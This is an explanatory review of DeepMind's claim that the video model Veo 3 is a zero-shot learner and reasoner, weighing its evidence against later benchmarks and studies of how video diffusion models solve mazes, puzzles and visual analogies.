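# Are video generators zero-shot reasoners? The DeepMind paper on Veo 3 and the replies to it

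## What the DeepMind paper claims and what "zero-shot" means in it

A video model is an AI system that generates a video from a text instruction, often starting from a given image. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (September 2025), Wiedemer, Li and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Veo 3, Google's video model at the time, pictures of mazes, blurred photographs, half-finished patterns and other visual problems, and asked for a video that shows the solution. Veo 3 managed many of these tasks even though, according to the paper, nobody had trained it for them. The researchers concluded that video models will become for vision what large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) have become for text.

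Computer vision, the field that extracts information from images, relies largely on task-specific models. Segment Anything outlines objects, the YOLO models find and label them, and other models trace edges. Language processing also used separate models for tasks such as translation and summarization, until LLMs took over most of that work. A foundation model is a single model that handles many tasks that people once built separate models for. "Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" predicts a "GPT-3 moment for vision", named after the 2020 OpenAI language model that could attempt many tasks from an instruction or a few examples.

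ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, listed *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* in 2026. The abstract there makes an important change to the 2025 version, which said video models "are on a path" to becoming general vision models, by softening this to "may be on a path". Google DeepMind's project page for the paper also uses the firmer 2025 wording. Google has since released newer video models, so the Veo 3 scores reflect its models as of 2025.

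### How Veo 3 turns noise into a clip

Veo 3 is a latent diffusion model, according to Google's technical report *Veo*. "Latent" refers to compression by an autoencoder, a network that turns each training video into a much smaller array of numbers covering all the frames together. The autoencoder can also turn such an array back into video. "Diffusion" refers to the training, in which software adds random noise to the compressed video and a second network learns to remove it.

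In the textbook form of diffusion, x₀ is the clean compressed video, ε is random noise and t is the noise level. The noisy version is

xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε

where aₜ shrinks and bₜ grows as t rises, until almost nothing but noise is left. The network receives xₜ, t and a caption c, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to make the average of ‖ε − estimate(xₜ, t, c)‖² as small as possible. Google gives no formula for Veo's own version.

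To make a new clip, a model of this kind runs the exercise without a clean video to start from:

1. The user supplies an instruction and, in DeepMind's tests, an image that serves as the first frame.
2. The computer draws an array of pure random noise, large enough for the whole clip.
3. The denoising network estimates the noise in the array and removes part of it. The instruction and the image steer the estimate.
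4. The network repeats this many times. Each pass is a denoising step.
5. The autoencoder turns the finished array into frames.

The model therefore generates all the frames of a clip together, rather than finishing the first before it begins the second. This matters for "chain-of-frames", the paper's proposal that a video model works through a problem frame by frame. Because the start is random, the same image and instruction give a different clip each time, which is why the researchers ran every task repeatedly.

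### The argument

Laid out as premises, the case runs like this:

1. LLMs became general through large-scale training on web data with a generative objective, which for them means continuing a text. Afterwards an instruction could replace task-specific training.
2. Developers train video models in a similar way: at large scale, on web data, to generate video.
3. Veo 3 already solves many visual tasks for which nobody trained or adapted it.
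4. Veo 3 does much better than Veo 2, its predecessor by about half a year.
5. So video models will become general-purpose foundation models for vision.

This is a forecast by analogy, so its conclusion could be false even if all the premises are true. Language and video models are trained in similar ways, which makes a similar outcome plausible. But their training objectives differ in detail, and web text is full of questions followed by written answers, while nobody outside Google can say how much of Veo's training video is structured like that. The fourth premise compares two Google models, Veo 2, announced in December 2024, and Veo 3, announced in May 2025. Veo 3 scores much higher on most of the tasks, but two data points are too few to show how long the gains will last.

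Wiedemer and colleagues anticipate two objections. The first is that generating a video costs more than running a task-specific model. They reply that prices fall, citing an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of running LLMs at a given level of performance drops between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The second is that Veo 3 scores below the best task-specific models on many tasks, and they reply that GPT-3 did too. Both replies rely on the history of language models, so they add little for a reader who doubts that vision will follow it. Their confidence also varies. They write in the introduction that video models "will become" foundation models, but in the closing paragraph they call the same transformation "conceivable". Elsewhere they write that video models will replace most task-specific models if they become cheap and reliable enough.

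Early reactions were divided in the same way. Willison, in a blog post also titled *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, called the paper's case "very convincing" and endorsed its analogy with LLMs. The Decoder's news report, *Deepmind says video models for visual tasks could become what LLMs are*, contrasted the paper's view with that of Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who considers generative world models a dead end and favors systems that predict without generating every pixel.

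### The test

The method is simple. For each task the authors sent Veo an image and a written instruction through Google's public interface for developers, and received an eight-second clip at 24 frames per second, or 192 frames. They sorted the tasks into four levels, each of which builds on the one before:

- Perception: taking in what an image contains, for example its edges or its separate objects.
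- Modeling: representing how the world behaves, for example that a rock sinks.
- Manipulation: changing the scene in a meaningful way, for example removing a background.
- Reasoning: carrying out a series of changes across space and time to reach a goal.

In the paper's example, solving a maze uses all four. The model has to see the maze, tell wall from floor, and move a mouse or a circle from start to finish.

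The first part of the study surveys 62 tasks. Veo 3 made twelve videos for each, 744 in total, and the authors judged which ones solved the task. They read any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability to solve the task, and a rate near one as a sign that it can do so reliably. The measurements are coarse, since most tasks were tested on one or two images.

The second part measures performance on seven tasks, using larger sets of images and mostly automatic scoring. It has no modeling task because the authors thought existing physics benchmarks covered modeling well.

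| Task | Level | Source of the test images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detection | Perception | BIPEDv2 dataset | 1,000 |
| Segmentation (outlining objects) | Perception | LVIS dataset | 2,000 |
| Object extraction (lining up animals) | Manipulation | Pictures from Nano Banana, Google's image model | 1,080 |
| Image editing | Manipulation | Emu-edit dataset | 60 |
| Maze solving | Reasoning | A maze generator, plus mazes drawn by hand | 8,000 |
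| Symmetry | Reasoning | Colored grids made by the authors | 1,500 |
| Analogies | Reasoning | KiVA benchmark | 4,000 |

Together the two parts come to 18,384 videos. More than two fifths of them are of mazes, and about 8,600 were made with Veo 2 for comparison. The broad claim that Veo 3 handles tasks from all over computer vision rests mainly on 744 of these videos.

### What "zero-shot" covers

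Wiedemer and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean that an instruction replaces fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and task-specific inference heads (extra output layers built for the task). Veo 3 easily meets this definition, because the researchers used the model as any customer would, without changing it.

Alongside its definition, the paper makes the stronger claim that Veo 3 was "neither trained nor adapted for" the tasks. "Not adapted" restates the definition, but "not trained" is about the model's history, which nobody can check from how the test was run. Elsewhere the paper says only that the model wasn't *explicitly* trained for the tasks, a weaker claim that leaves room for training videos that happen to show them.

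The DeepMind paper concedes that denoising is an exception to its zero-shot claim. In this task, one of 62, Veo 3 has to clean up a noisy photograph, and diffusion models are trained to remove noise. But the task differs from the training, in which the network removes noise from compressed video as an intermediate step in generating a clip. In the task, the noise is in the picture itself, in four different kinds, and the model has to produce a video in which it disappears. The exception is therefore perhaps less damaging to the claim than it sounds.

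The modeling tasks pose a bigger problem for the strong claim, though the paper does not list them as exceptions. In one, a hand holds an object over water and the instruction reads "The hand lets go of the object." The right answer is a realistic continuation, which is what developers train video models to produce. Such a task can show how well the model has learned what it was trained to do, but it gives little evidence about transfer to new tasks.

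Wiedemer and colleagues describe their prompts as carefully chosen, and they tried ten wordings of the symmetry task. The share of correct solutions was 40 percentage points higher with the best wording than with the worst on familiar shapes, and 64 points higher on random patterns. Rewording a prompt doesn't change the model, so the result still counts as zero-shot. But the researchers did adapt the prompt to the task, and a user with a new problem would have to do the same.

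The best clue that training videos help is in the DeepMind paper itself. Veo 3 outlined objects more accurately when the instruction asked for a green background than when it asked for a white one, with an average overlap of 0.74 against 0.66 between its outlines and the correct ones. The paper suggests that the widespread use of green screens may be the reason. If so, Veo 3 was drawing on many training examples that resembled the task, with a figure cut out against flat green.

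None of this would weaken the analogy with language models. GPT-3 had presumably read plenty of translations before anyone asked it to translate, and people still call the result zero-shot. A zero-shot success in this sense shows that one model can do a task on request, not that the task was new to it. Whether the model worked out something new or recombined clips of people doing the same thing depends on the training data.

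### What Google has disclosed about the training data

Google has disclosed very little about Veo 3's training data. Its technical report describes a large dataset of images, videos and annotations, with captions that Gemini models (Google's LLMs) wrote at several levels of detail. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), dated May 23, adds audio. Neither document names a dataset. Google's *Veo 2 Model Card* gives nearly the same description apart from the audio, so the public record does not explain why Veo 3 does so much better than Veo 2. Newer model cards are no more detailed. In the card for Veo 3.1 Lite, Google DeepMind (2026) describes the model as based on Veo 3 and refers readers elsewhere for the training data. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a later model that generates video, is about as brief as the earlier cards.

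YouTube, which Google owns, is the obvious candidate for a source. In *Our commitment to responsible AI development*, YouTube confirms that it uses uploaded videos to improve YouTube and Google products, including through AI, but does not mention Veo. Telecomlive's *Did Google use YouTube videos to train its new AI video model* quotes YouTube's product chief, Johanna Voolich, as telling reporters that the models were trained on public internet data and "some YouTube content". This is a second-hand report about the first Veo, so it makes it likely, but not certain, that Veo 3 was trained on YouTube footage. YouTube hosts many videos of people solving mazes and Sudokus, retouching photographs and cutting out backgrounds.

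Google says it removed duplicate and conceptually similar videos from the training data, partly so that the model would not rely too heavily on particular items. This makes the model less likely to copy a single clip, and it may also have reduced the number of clips of the same kind, such as videos of mazes. Google does not say how similar two videos had to be for it to remove one, so outsiders cannot tell how many videos of any kind remained.

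The test images give some reason to think Veo 3 wasn't simply copying. Wiedemer and colleagues drew many of them by hand or generated them for the study, so those exact pictures cannot have been in the training set. Four puzzles came from images on Reddit, where copies might well have circulated, and Veo 3 failed three of them. But new images don't rule out training on similar tasks, such as solving other mazes, and Wiedemer and colleagues report no search of the training data for videos that resemble their tasks. Gemini models captioned the videos, so Google could presumably use one to search the captions. Until it does, "not explicitly trained for" is a believable description of Google's intentions, but there is no evidence for or against the stronger reading of "not trained for".

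### The prompt rewriter and the Gemini control

"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" tests Veo 3 together with a prompt rewriter, a language model in Google's interface that rewrites the user's instruction before the video model receives it. Rewriting normally helps because a fuller description produces a better clip. In a test of problem-solving, however, the rewriter might solve the problem itself and give the video model a description of the solution to draw.

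Veo 3 completed a four-by-four Sudoku in two thirds of its attempts, but "Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" says the solution likely came from the language model that rewrites the prompts. The prompt did not contain the numbers in the grid, which appear only in the image. If this explanation is right, the rewriter must have had access to the image as well as the text, so it could in principle have solved any task in the study.

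The DeepMind researchers respond in two ways. First, they treat the rewriter and the video model as a single black box and credit the results to the whole system. That is reasonable for a customer who only wants a solved maze, but the paper's title is about *video models*, so it matters a great deal which part did the solving. Second, they ran a control experiment in which they gave the input images of three tasks (robot navigation, mazes and symmetry) to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest LLMs, and found that it could not reliably solve them from the image alone.

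The paper reports numbers for mazes, where the setup favored Gemini. Gemini could reason step by step and had to give its route as a list of coordinates, and the start and goal were redrawn as squares to make the grid easier to read. It still struggled with the images. When it got the same mazes as text, it beat Veo 3 on the small ones and fell behind only on the largest. Gemini's trouble with the images was therefore at least partly in seeing the maze, since it could often plan the route once it had the layout.

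This makes it unlikely that a language model of Gemini's strength works out the whole answer to these three tasks from the picture and passes it to the video generator in words. Although there are only three, these tasks account for about half of all the videos. For robot navigation and symmetry, however, the paper gives its conclusion without numbers. The researchers ran no such control for the analogies or for most of the survey.

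The rewriter could also help without solving the task. A rewriter that cannot solve a maze can still explain what a legal move looks like, or describe a pattern in words that make it easier to mirror, and a control that asks for complete solutions would miss this. "Not reliably" also allows for occasional successes, which matter wherever the paper counts the best of ten attempts. The paper doesn't identify the rewriter as Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it was a smaller model, as one might expect of a component that runs on every request, the paper's case is stronger than it claims.

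Wiedemer and colleagues do not report the rewritten prompts or any results with the rewriter turned off, though either would settle much of this. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* explains how to turn the rewriter off, but it is unclear whether that worked for the preview version of Veo 3 that they tested.

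## Whether Veo 3 reasons, and where the reasoning would happen

Language models became better at hard problems when they wrote out intermediate steps before answering, a practice called chain-of-thought. These steps can affect the answer because each piece of text the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Wiedemer and colleagues propose that video models have an equivalent, which they call chain-of-frames. A video model could move an object in one frame and continue from its new position in the next.

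"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" states its idea about chain-of-frames more strongly in one place than in another. In the running text, chain-of-frames "might enable" video models to solve problems that need step-by-step reasoning, while in a highlighted takeaway it "enables" them to reason. The paper also uses the term as another name for video generation, and in that sense every video has a chain of frames, whether or not any reasoning took place.

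The statement that Veo 3 reasons can mean three things, and each needs different evidence:

- The final answer is right. Checking a single frame can establish this.
- The intermediate frames are valid, so that nothing passes through a wall or breaks a rule on the way. This requires a check of the whole video.
- The intermediate frames produce the answer. This requires an experiment that interferes with the generation, because a video can show a flawless route that the model had settled before any frame was finished.

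### Mazes, symmetry and analogies

DeepMind's maze test checks the route as well as the ending. A red circle has to slide along white paths to a green circle. Software tracked the red circle through every frame and rejected any video in which the red circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. On 5×5 mazes, Veo 3 reached 78% at pass@10 (at least one of ten videos was correct), compared with 14% for Veo 2, which often made illegal moves early in the clip. Veo 3 can produce valid routes, but not reliably. In another maze from the survey, where a mouse looks for cheese, only 2 of 12 videos succeeded.

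It is less clear that the frames helped. Nano Banana, Google's image model, draws the whole route in one edit, and it matched or beat Veo 3 on the rectangular mazes. It failed on all the irregular ones, which the researchers made by flipping and rotating ten hand-drawn mazes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from text, fell behind Veo 3 only on the largest mazes. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude from both comparisons that it helps to solve a visual task step by step in a visual medium. The results on the irregular mazes fit that conclusion, but on the rectangular ones a model that made no video did at least as well. The three systems also differ in many ways besides whether they produce frames.

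The symmetry test checks only the finished pattern. Veo 3 received a 10×16 grid with a colored pattern on the left half and had to mirror it on the right without a single wrong cell. It beat Veo 2 and Nano Banana by a large margin, but its score depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and the ranking of the prompts fits poorly with chain-of-frames. The best prompt left no room for intermediate steps. It asked for the reflection "instantly" and scored 48% on familiar shapes and 68% on random patterns. A prompt that asked for the cells to fill in "one by one" scored 32% and 12%. These prompts differ in other ways too, and the researchers report that a step-by-step instruction does help with mazes. The low scores show that the skill is fragile, but they don't prove that Veo 3 cannot mirror a pattern, because a bad prompt may also lead the model to misread the request.

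Each analogy gave Veo 3 a pair of objects that differed in one respect, plus a third object, and Veo 3 had to generate a fourth that differed from the third in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged which of three candidate answers the result most resembled, so guessing would score 33%. Veo 3 could complete analogies about color and size, but it scored below chance on reflection and rotation, and those scores fell further when the researchers took a majority vote over several videos.

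The effect of voting shows that the errors are systematic. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 25% of its videos, one wrong answer in 50%, and the other wrong answer in 25%. In a vote among many videos, the most common wrong answer nearly always wins, so the score falls from 25% to near zero. If the model were guessing at random, voting would leave the score near chance. Wiedemer and colleagues found that Veo 3 tends to reflect or rotate the object along a different axis from the one in the example, while Veo 2 tends to copy the object unchanged. Veo 3 thus seems to recognize the kind of change in the example but not its direction. Scoring the best of ten videos would have hidden these systematic errors, because one correct video would have been enough to pass.

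### Right endings reached by wrong steps

Veo 3's success rate on one task in DeepMind's survey depends heavily on whether the steps are checked as well as the result. The prompt asked for a person to retrieve a walnut from an aquarium. In 11 of 12 videos the person got it out with a tool, but in 10 of those 11 something passed through the glass.

*VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap on 50 problems chosen because their steps matter. Veo 3.1, a newer version of Veo 3, ended on a correct frame in 66% of its videos, but only 30% were correct throughout. For OpenAI's video model, Sora 2, the figures were 70% and 24%. The paper calls reaching a correct ending through a wrong process "outcome-hacking", though the results are not evidence of intent. The gap may be smaller on other tasks.

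Their full benchmark has 309 problems, and a video passes only if some frame reaches the goal and no sampled frame breaks a rule. With GPT-5 judging one frame per second, Veo 3.1 passed 20.3% of the problems and Sora 2 passed 23.3%. Counting the best of eight attempts raised these rates to 43.2% and 58.6%. Veo 3.1's 20.3% rose to 28.2% when the judge was given one frame every two seconds, and fell to 15.4% at two frames per second. The judge found more errors when it was given more frames, so even 20.3% is probably too high.

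In *MMGR* (2025), Cai, Qiu and colleagues tested Veo 3, Sora 2 and the open model Wan 2.2. On mathematics problems, they report 74% correct final answers but only 12% correct intermediate steps, and they suspect that the models memorized answer patterns. For Veo 3, the prompt rewriter is another possible source of the answers. In either case, the steps shown on screen cannot have produced most of the correct answers. All the models scored below 10% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

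*ViGoR-Bench* (2026), by Han, Huang and colleagues, scored process and result separately and seems to show the opposite gap, with process ahead of result. Veo 3 averaged 55.8 out of 100 for its process but reached the right final state in only 8.4% of cases. Sora 2 Pro got 57.4 and 10.1%. The paper calls this an "Illusion of Reasoning". However, half of the process score is for visual quality and for leaving the background unchanged. On the part that measures progress toward the solution, Veo 3 scored 31.9. The benchmark also judges the result by the last frame, which puts Veo 3 at a disadvantage because it often keeps animating after it has finished a task.

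Han and colleagues also tested image models, and Nano Banana Pro solved 46.4% of the problems without producing any video. When a language model split the problems into steps for the image models to draw one after another, Nano Banana Pro's score fell to 40.2%, while the older Nano Banana's rose from 16.3% to 22.3%. A model can therefore get the right answer without showing steps, and adding them doesn't always help.

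The MME-CoF benchmark from October 2025 was the broadest early test of Veo 3. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) covered 12 categories, including physics, geometry, charts and medical images, and made six videos per prompt. Veo 3 could follow a short route with few branches, though not on every attempt. On long routes with many branches, it almost always failed, making wrong turns and jumps. It also struggled with abstract logic and with strict geometry, such as folding a flat net into a solid. The researchers concluded that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own, though they might be useful alongside dedicated reasoning models. The study used a few hand-picked cases in each category, so the pattern of strengths and weaknesses is more informative than any single success rate. That pattern weakens the case for calling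 Veo 3 a reasoner, because reasoning matters most when a problem takes many dependent steps.

### Frames or denoising steps

Guo and colleagues describe each frame as building on the last. But a diffusion model like Veo 3 denoises all the frames together, so later frames can influence earlier ones. In March 2026, Wang, Cai and colleagues argued in *Demystifying Video Reasoning* that the reasoning instead happens across denoising steps, on all frames at once. They call this chain-of-steps.

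To see what a model is doing partway through, they decoded its current guess at the finished video. Their models use flow matching, a form of diffusion in which the noisy video is

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

with x₀ the clean video and ε the noise, as before. The network estimates v = ε − x₀, the difference between the two. Rearranging gives its guess at the clean video:

x̂₀ = xₜ − t · v(xₜ, t, c)

Decoding x̂₀ at each denoising step gives a series of full-length drafts of the video. Early drafts of a maze video show several faint routes at once, which fade until one is left. In tic-tac-toe, several squares light up before the model picks one. The researchers inspected 200 examples by eye and found such overlapping candidates in 72%.

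These drafts have a simpler explanation than a search through the options. Training minimizes the squared error of the model's estimate, so when the model is unsure, its best estimate is an average of the possible videos. An average of several routes looks like several faint routes, so any diffusion model that is unsure should produce such drafts, whether or not it compares the options. Wang and colleagues respond that the candidates make sense for the task, unlike ordinary blur, and are more common in a model tuned for reasoning than in general video models. That makes it likely that the drafts reflect something the model has learned about the task, but it does not show how the model chooses.

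Their noise experiment is better evidence because it interferes with the generation. Replacing all frames with random noise at a single denoising step cut the model's score on a reasoning benchmark from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing a single frame with noise at every step lowered the score much less. If the model worked out the answer frame by frame, with each frame depending on the one before, destroying one frame should have disrupted the frames after it. Instead, the model could restore the frame from its neighbors.

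This counts against a strict reading of chain-of-frames. The support for chain-of-steps is weaker, because one disruption affects every frame and the other affects only a single frame. Wiping the whole video partway through might also hurt a model that was only refining the picture. The experiments used open models, Wan and LTX, mostly with extra training on reasoning videos. Veo 3 is also a diffusion model, so it may well work similarly, but nobody outside Google can run the same test on it.

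Models without the extra training also settle on a route early in denoising. *Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) found that after 5 of 40 denoising steps, the movement in Wan 2.2's draft videos of small mazes was 93% similar to the movement in the finished videos. The route depended largely on the random starting noise. Adding fresh noise partway through usually led back to nearly the same route, whereas starting from different noise often produced a different one.

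These findings support the chain-of-steps account of where the route forms, but they fit less well with the idea that the model gradually weighs alternatives. Wang and colleagues found their models most sensitive to disruption around steps 20 to 30, long after the route was settled in Wan 2.2 in the other study. If the starting noise largely fixes the route, each video is more like one draw from a set of plausible plans than a search for the best plan. Newman and colleagues also saw success drop sharply once a route needed about 12 moves. They raised accuracy on long mazes from 7% to 67% by screening many early drafts and joining several videos. But the program that picked the drafts used the positions of the goal and the obstacles, so part of the gain came from that program.

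Adding denoising steps does not seem to let a video model reason for longer. Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026), in *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, trained models to predict how balls bounce in a box. With five balls, each collision affects the ones that follow, and models that generated all frames together became less accurate as the videos got longer. Raising the number of denoising steps from 50 to 200 brought no consistent benefit. Models that generated the frames in order stayed accurate. With a single ball, where no chain of collisions arises, both kinds of model did about equally well, so the length of the video was not the cause of the decline.

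Diaz Chao and colleagues also prove that if the first frames allow only one possible future, a network that estimates the clean video perfectly must produce that future in a single pass. The whole calculation then has to fit into a fixed number of layers, and repeating the pass adds nothing. Real networks are imperfect, which may be why extra denoising steps did help, up to about 50. The proof is compatible with chain-of-steps as a description of how an answer forms, but it undermines the analogy with written reasoning, where a language model can write more steps when a problem is harder.

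### Models that generate frames in order

Chain-of-frames may still accurately describe models that work differently from Veo 3. In *ViDecide* (November 2026), Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained a version of Wan 2.2 to generate a solution in causal order, with each new segment depending on the ones before it, and to stop when the puzzle was finished. They compared it with other versions of the same model trained with the same data and budget. A video counted as a success only if every move was legal and it ended at the goal.

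One of the alternatives was S2PD (Hu, Olmeda Reino and Tewari, 2026), which lays out the structure of a video in order and then refines the details of all frames together.

| Test | All frames together | S2PD | Frame by frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowFree (connecting colored dots) | 1.1% | 68.1% | 77.9% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 50.8% | 75.7% | 83.0% |
| Six planning puzzles | 22.3% | 64.5% | 74.8% |
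| Planning with a robot and blocks | 42.6% | 62.9% | 70.1% |

The frame-by-frame model could also decide when to stop, which gave it an added advantage. S2PD had a fixed length and still did far better than joint generation, so the order itself seems to matter. Hu and colleagues report the same advantage for ordered generation in their tests on games and physical simulations. The full ViDecide method makes further changes to the training, including practice on the model's own mistakes. It raised average success to 83.8%, compared with 23.3% for standard fine-tuning.

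Denoising still matters in these models. Zhang and colleagues write that within each segment, the next move forms mainly in the early denoising steps. When they concentrated training on high noise levels, where the next move is still hidden, average success rose by 37 points. So a model can work through a puzzle segment by segment and settle each move during denoising. How much happens during denoising also depends on the model's design. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising*, built a model that works out, once per frame, how the scene develops and leaves the repeated denoising to a smaller part that draws the picture. It matched or beat strong frame-by-frame models on quality.

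ViDecide also casts doubt on mazes as a test of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues left them out of their main comparison because every method, including joint generation, exceeded 98% after training. They argue that a maze does not require reasoning from one state to the next, since the model can draw the route as a single shape. If so, maze solving, Veo 3's best-known reasoning result, is little evidence that it can handle a chain of dependent decisions.

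On puzzles that do need such a chain, general video models did badly without training on them. Veo 3.1 solved 5% of the Sokoban puzzles and none in the other three groups, even under more lenient marking. Seedance 2.5, a newer model from ByteDance, did best on the six planning puzzles, with 20%. These figures come from only 20 to 30 puzzles per group, but the trained models scored far higher.

The trained models can more plausibly be called reasoners, because they also solved some puzzles harder than those they were trained on. After training on Sokoban puzzles with at most three boxes, the frame-by-frame model solved 37% of puzzles with five boxes, compared with 2% for joint generation. That suggests it learned reusable rules rather than merely copying solutions. But it learned them from thousands of solved examples of the same game, so it is not a zero-shot reasoner in the sense DeepMind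 claimed for Veo 3.

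## Whether video models are becoming general vision models

Wiedemer and colleagues predict that video models will become foundation models for vision, much broader than a model that learned Sokoban from thousands of solved examples, which is still a specialist however well it plays. They give four reasons: Veo 3 did far better than Veo 2, results improved with more attempts, the cost of running models tends to fall, and GPT-3 also did worse than specialized models when it was released.

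### The four grounds

Two model versions are too few to establish a trend, and some scores have little room to rise. Veo 3 already scores 78% on 5×5 mazes at pass@10, so the next version cannot gain as many points as Veo 3 gained over Veo 2. If that gain came from a one-off change in the training data, it would also not be repeated.

Later scores suggest that progress continued. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (Geirhos, Li and colleagues, 2026), a July follow-up from the same DeepMind group, used a test called VPCT. In this test, a ball rolls down ramps and the model has to show which of three buckets it lands in. Veo 3.1 was right in 41.3% of its videos and Gemini Omni Flash, a later Google model, in 56.3%. Guessing would score 33%. These scores can't be plotted on one curve with the maze scores, because the models and the task are different.

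The second ground is weaker than it looks. Wiedemer and colleagues report that pass@10 was consistently higher than pass@1, "with no signs of a plateau". But pass@k cannot fall as attempts are added, since one success is enough. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that guesses randomly among three buckets therefore scores 33% at pass@1 and 98% at pass@10. On VPCT, the image model Nano Banana Pro went from 45% at pass@1 to 99% at pass@10, but a majority vote over its ten answers was right only 48% of the time. The formula also makes one of Veo 3's best results less impressive. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture containing one to nine of them, Veo 3 produced the right number in 93% of cases at pass@10, while random guessing would reach 69%.

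Generating several videos helps most when there is a way to identify a correct one. A program can check a route through a maze, so a user can generate ten videos and keep one that solves it. A depth map, which records the distance to each point in a scene, is much harder to check without already knowing the distances. More attempts should therefore help more with puzzles than with perception, which makes up much of computer vision.

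Geirhos and colleagues put the price of one Veo 3.1 video at $3.20, so ten attempts at a single maze cost $32. In November, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced 30% lower pricing for a newer Google video model, a drop by a factor of about 1.4. The DeepMind paper's forecast borrows Epoch AI's estimates of how fast language model prices fall, the lowest of which is 9-fold a year. One price cut can't establish a trend, but this one doesn't suggest that video prices are falling as fast as the forecast assumes.

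GPT-3 shows that a general model can start behind the specialists and overtake them later. Veo 3's edge-detection score of 0.77, against 0.90 for the best specialist, is therefore consistent with the forecast, but it doesn't support it, because a model that never catches up would also trail. The precedent is useful only if video models can improve as language models did. Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to a language model before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to carry out requests, and they expect similar training to raise its scores. Researchers have since tried something close to this.

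### How later models score

VBVR-Bench, from *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), scores generated solutions to visual puzzles from 0 to 1. People scored 0.974, Sora 2 scored 0.546 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.480. The open model Wan 2.2 scored 0.371 at first and 0.685 after training on the suite's collection of about a million reasoning videos. That put it ahead of both commercial models, but the test puzzles came from the same suite as its training data. Wang and colleagues used this trained model in their chain-of-steps experiments, where they disrupted it with noise.

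*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published in August, tested the trained models on tasks from outside the suite. The benchmark has 27 tasks, such as untying a knot or solving the Tower of Hanoi, and 810 problems, mostly shown in realistic pictures. Gemini 3 Flash judges each video by rating its progress toward the goal and counting how often it breaks each rule. A rule broken x times earns 1/(x + 1) points, and the final score is the average of these points across the rules, multiplied by the progress rating. A video that does nothing scores low even though it breaks no rules, as does one that reaches the goal by breaking rules.

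The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100. MiniMax-H3 scored 44.4, Kling 3.0 44.0, Sora 2 36.7 and Veo 3.1 32.0. Videos earn partial credit, so 51.0 does not mean that Seedance solved half of the problems. The judge agreed with human preferences in only 73% of paired comparisons, so small gaps between models mean little. He and colleagues kept only tasks that, in a trial, at least one current model solved and at least one failed. The scores therefore measure performance on problems at the edge of what video models could do in 2026, and a different choice of tasks would raise or lower them all.

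The benchmark is more informative about what the extra training achieved. He and colleagues grouped their tasks by how closely they resembled the VBVR training videos, and compared each model before and after that training:

| Model | Similar tasks | Partly similar tasks | Dissimilar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 15.3 → 55.8 | 17.8 → 34.9 | 29.2 → 35.4 |
| Wan 2.1 | 11.3 → 25.1 | 17.0 → 20.2 | 25.6 → 22.0 |
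| LTX-2.3 | 15.0 → 24.1 | 18.2 → 23.6 | 15.5 → 19.2 |

Some of the skill carries over from abstract training videos to realistic test pictures. But the gains shrink as the tasks become less familiar, and Wan 2.1 got slightly worse on the dissimilar ones. Instruction tuning mattered for language models because it improved their handling of requests they hadn't been trained on, and training on reasoning videos has so far done this only weakly for video models.

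WorldReasonBench, a benchmark of about 400 cases from Tsinghua University, tests whether models can continue a scene in a way that makes physical, social and logical sense. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*, Seedance 2.0 also led this benchmark, with a score of 39.8, and no open model exceeded 17.9. Veo 3.1 Fast scored highest on world knowledge, with 55.0. Logic was the hardest category for every model. The newer Seedance 2.5 also did badly on the planning puzzles in the ViDecide study.

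All these tests involve solving problems or predicting events. A general vision model would also have to do routine perception, such as outlining objects or judging distance, and the evidence on that comes from other work.

### Realistic pictures and worked examples

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that video models do badly on many tests because the pictures look nothing like ordinary video. Their remedy, visual prompt engineering, redraws the problem before the video model receives it:

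1. A person or a language model proposes a new look for the task, for example a billiard ball and wooden shelves in place of a circle and black lines.
2. An image model redraws the picture, keeping the layout unchanged.
3. A second model picks the most faithful of several versions.
4. The video model generates its solution from the new picture.

Redrawing the VPCT pictures realistically raised Veo 3.1's score from 41.3% to 59.3% and Omni Flash's from 56.3% to 67.5%, with each figure based on 1,000 videos. The researchers checked that redrawing had not made the problems easier. Pictures with depth but unnatural textures brought no significant gain for most models, so realism seems to matter more than a three-dimensional look. In a separate experiment, people judged whether objects in Veo 3.1's videos kept their shape and stayed in the scene, since a model can hardly solve a problem if they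 don't. The share of videos that passed was 0% for scenes made of plain shapes and 59% for fully realistic scenes.

When a language model proposed 20 new looks for a task of sorting three numbers, the best one raised Veo 3.1's score from 4% to 76%. The best of 20 new wordings reached 86%. Picking the best version after seeing the scores inflates both figures, but luck alone could hardly explain gains this large. The results support Wiedemer and colleagues' argument that their scores were a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, so a low score on a line drawing is poor evidence that a video model lacks an ability.

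It is still good evidence of how the model performs on line drawings. A general vision model should cope with diagrams as well as photographs. Realism doesn't remove the whole problem either, since VGI-Bench uses realistic pictures and even the best model tested on it is far from reliable. For some tasks, He and colleagues also spelled out the full solution in the prompt, and the models still often failed to carry it out.

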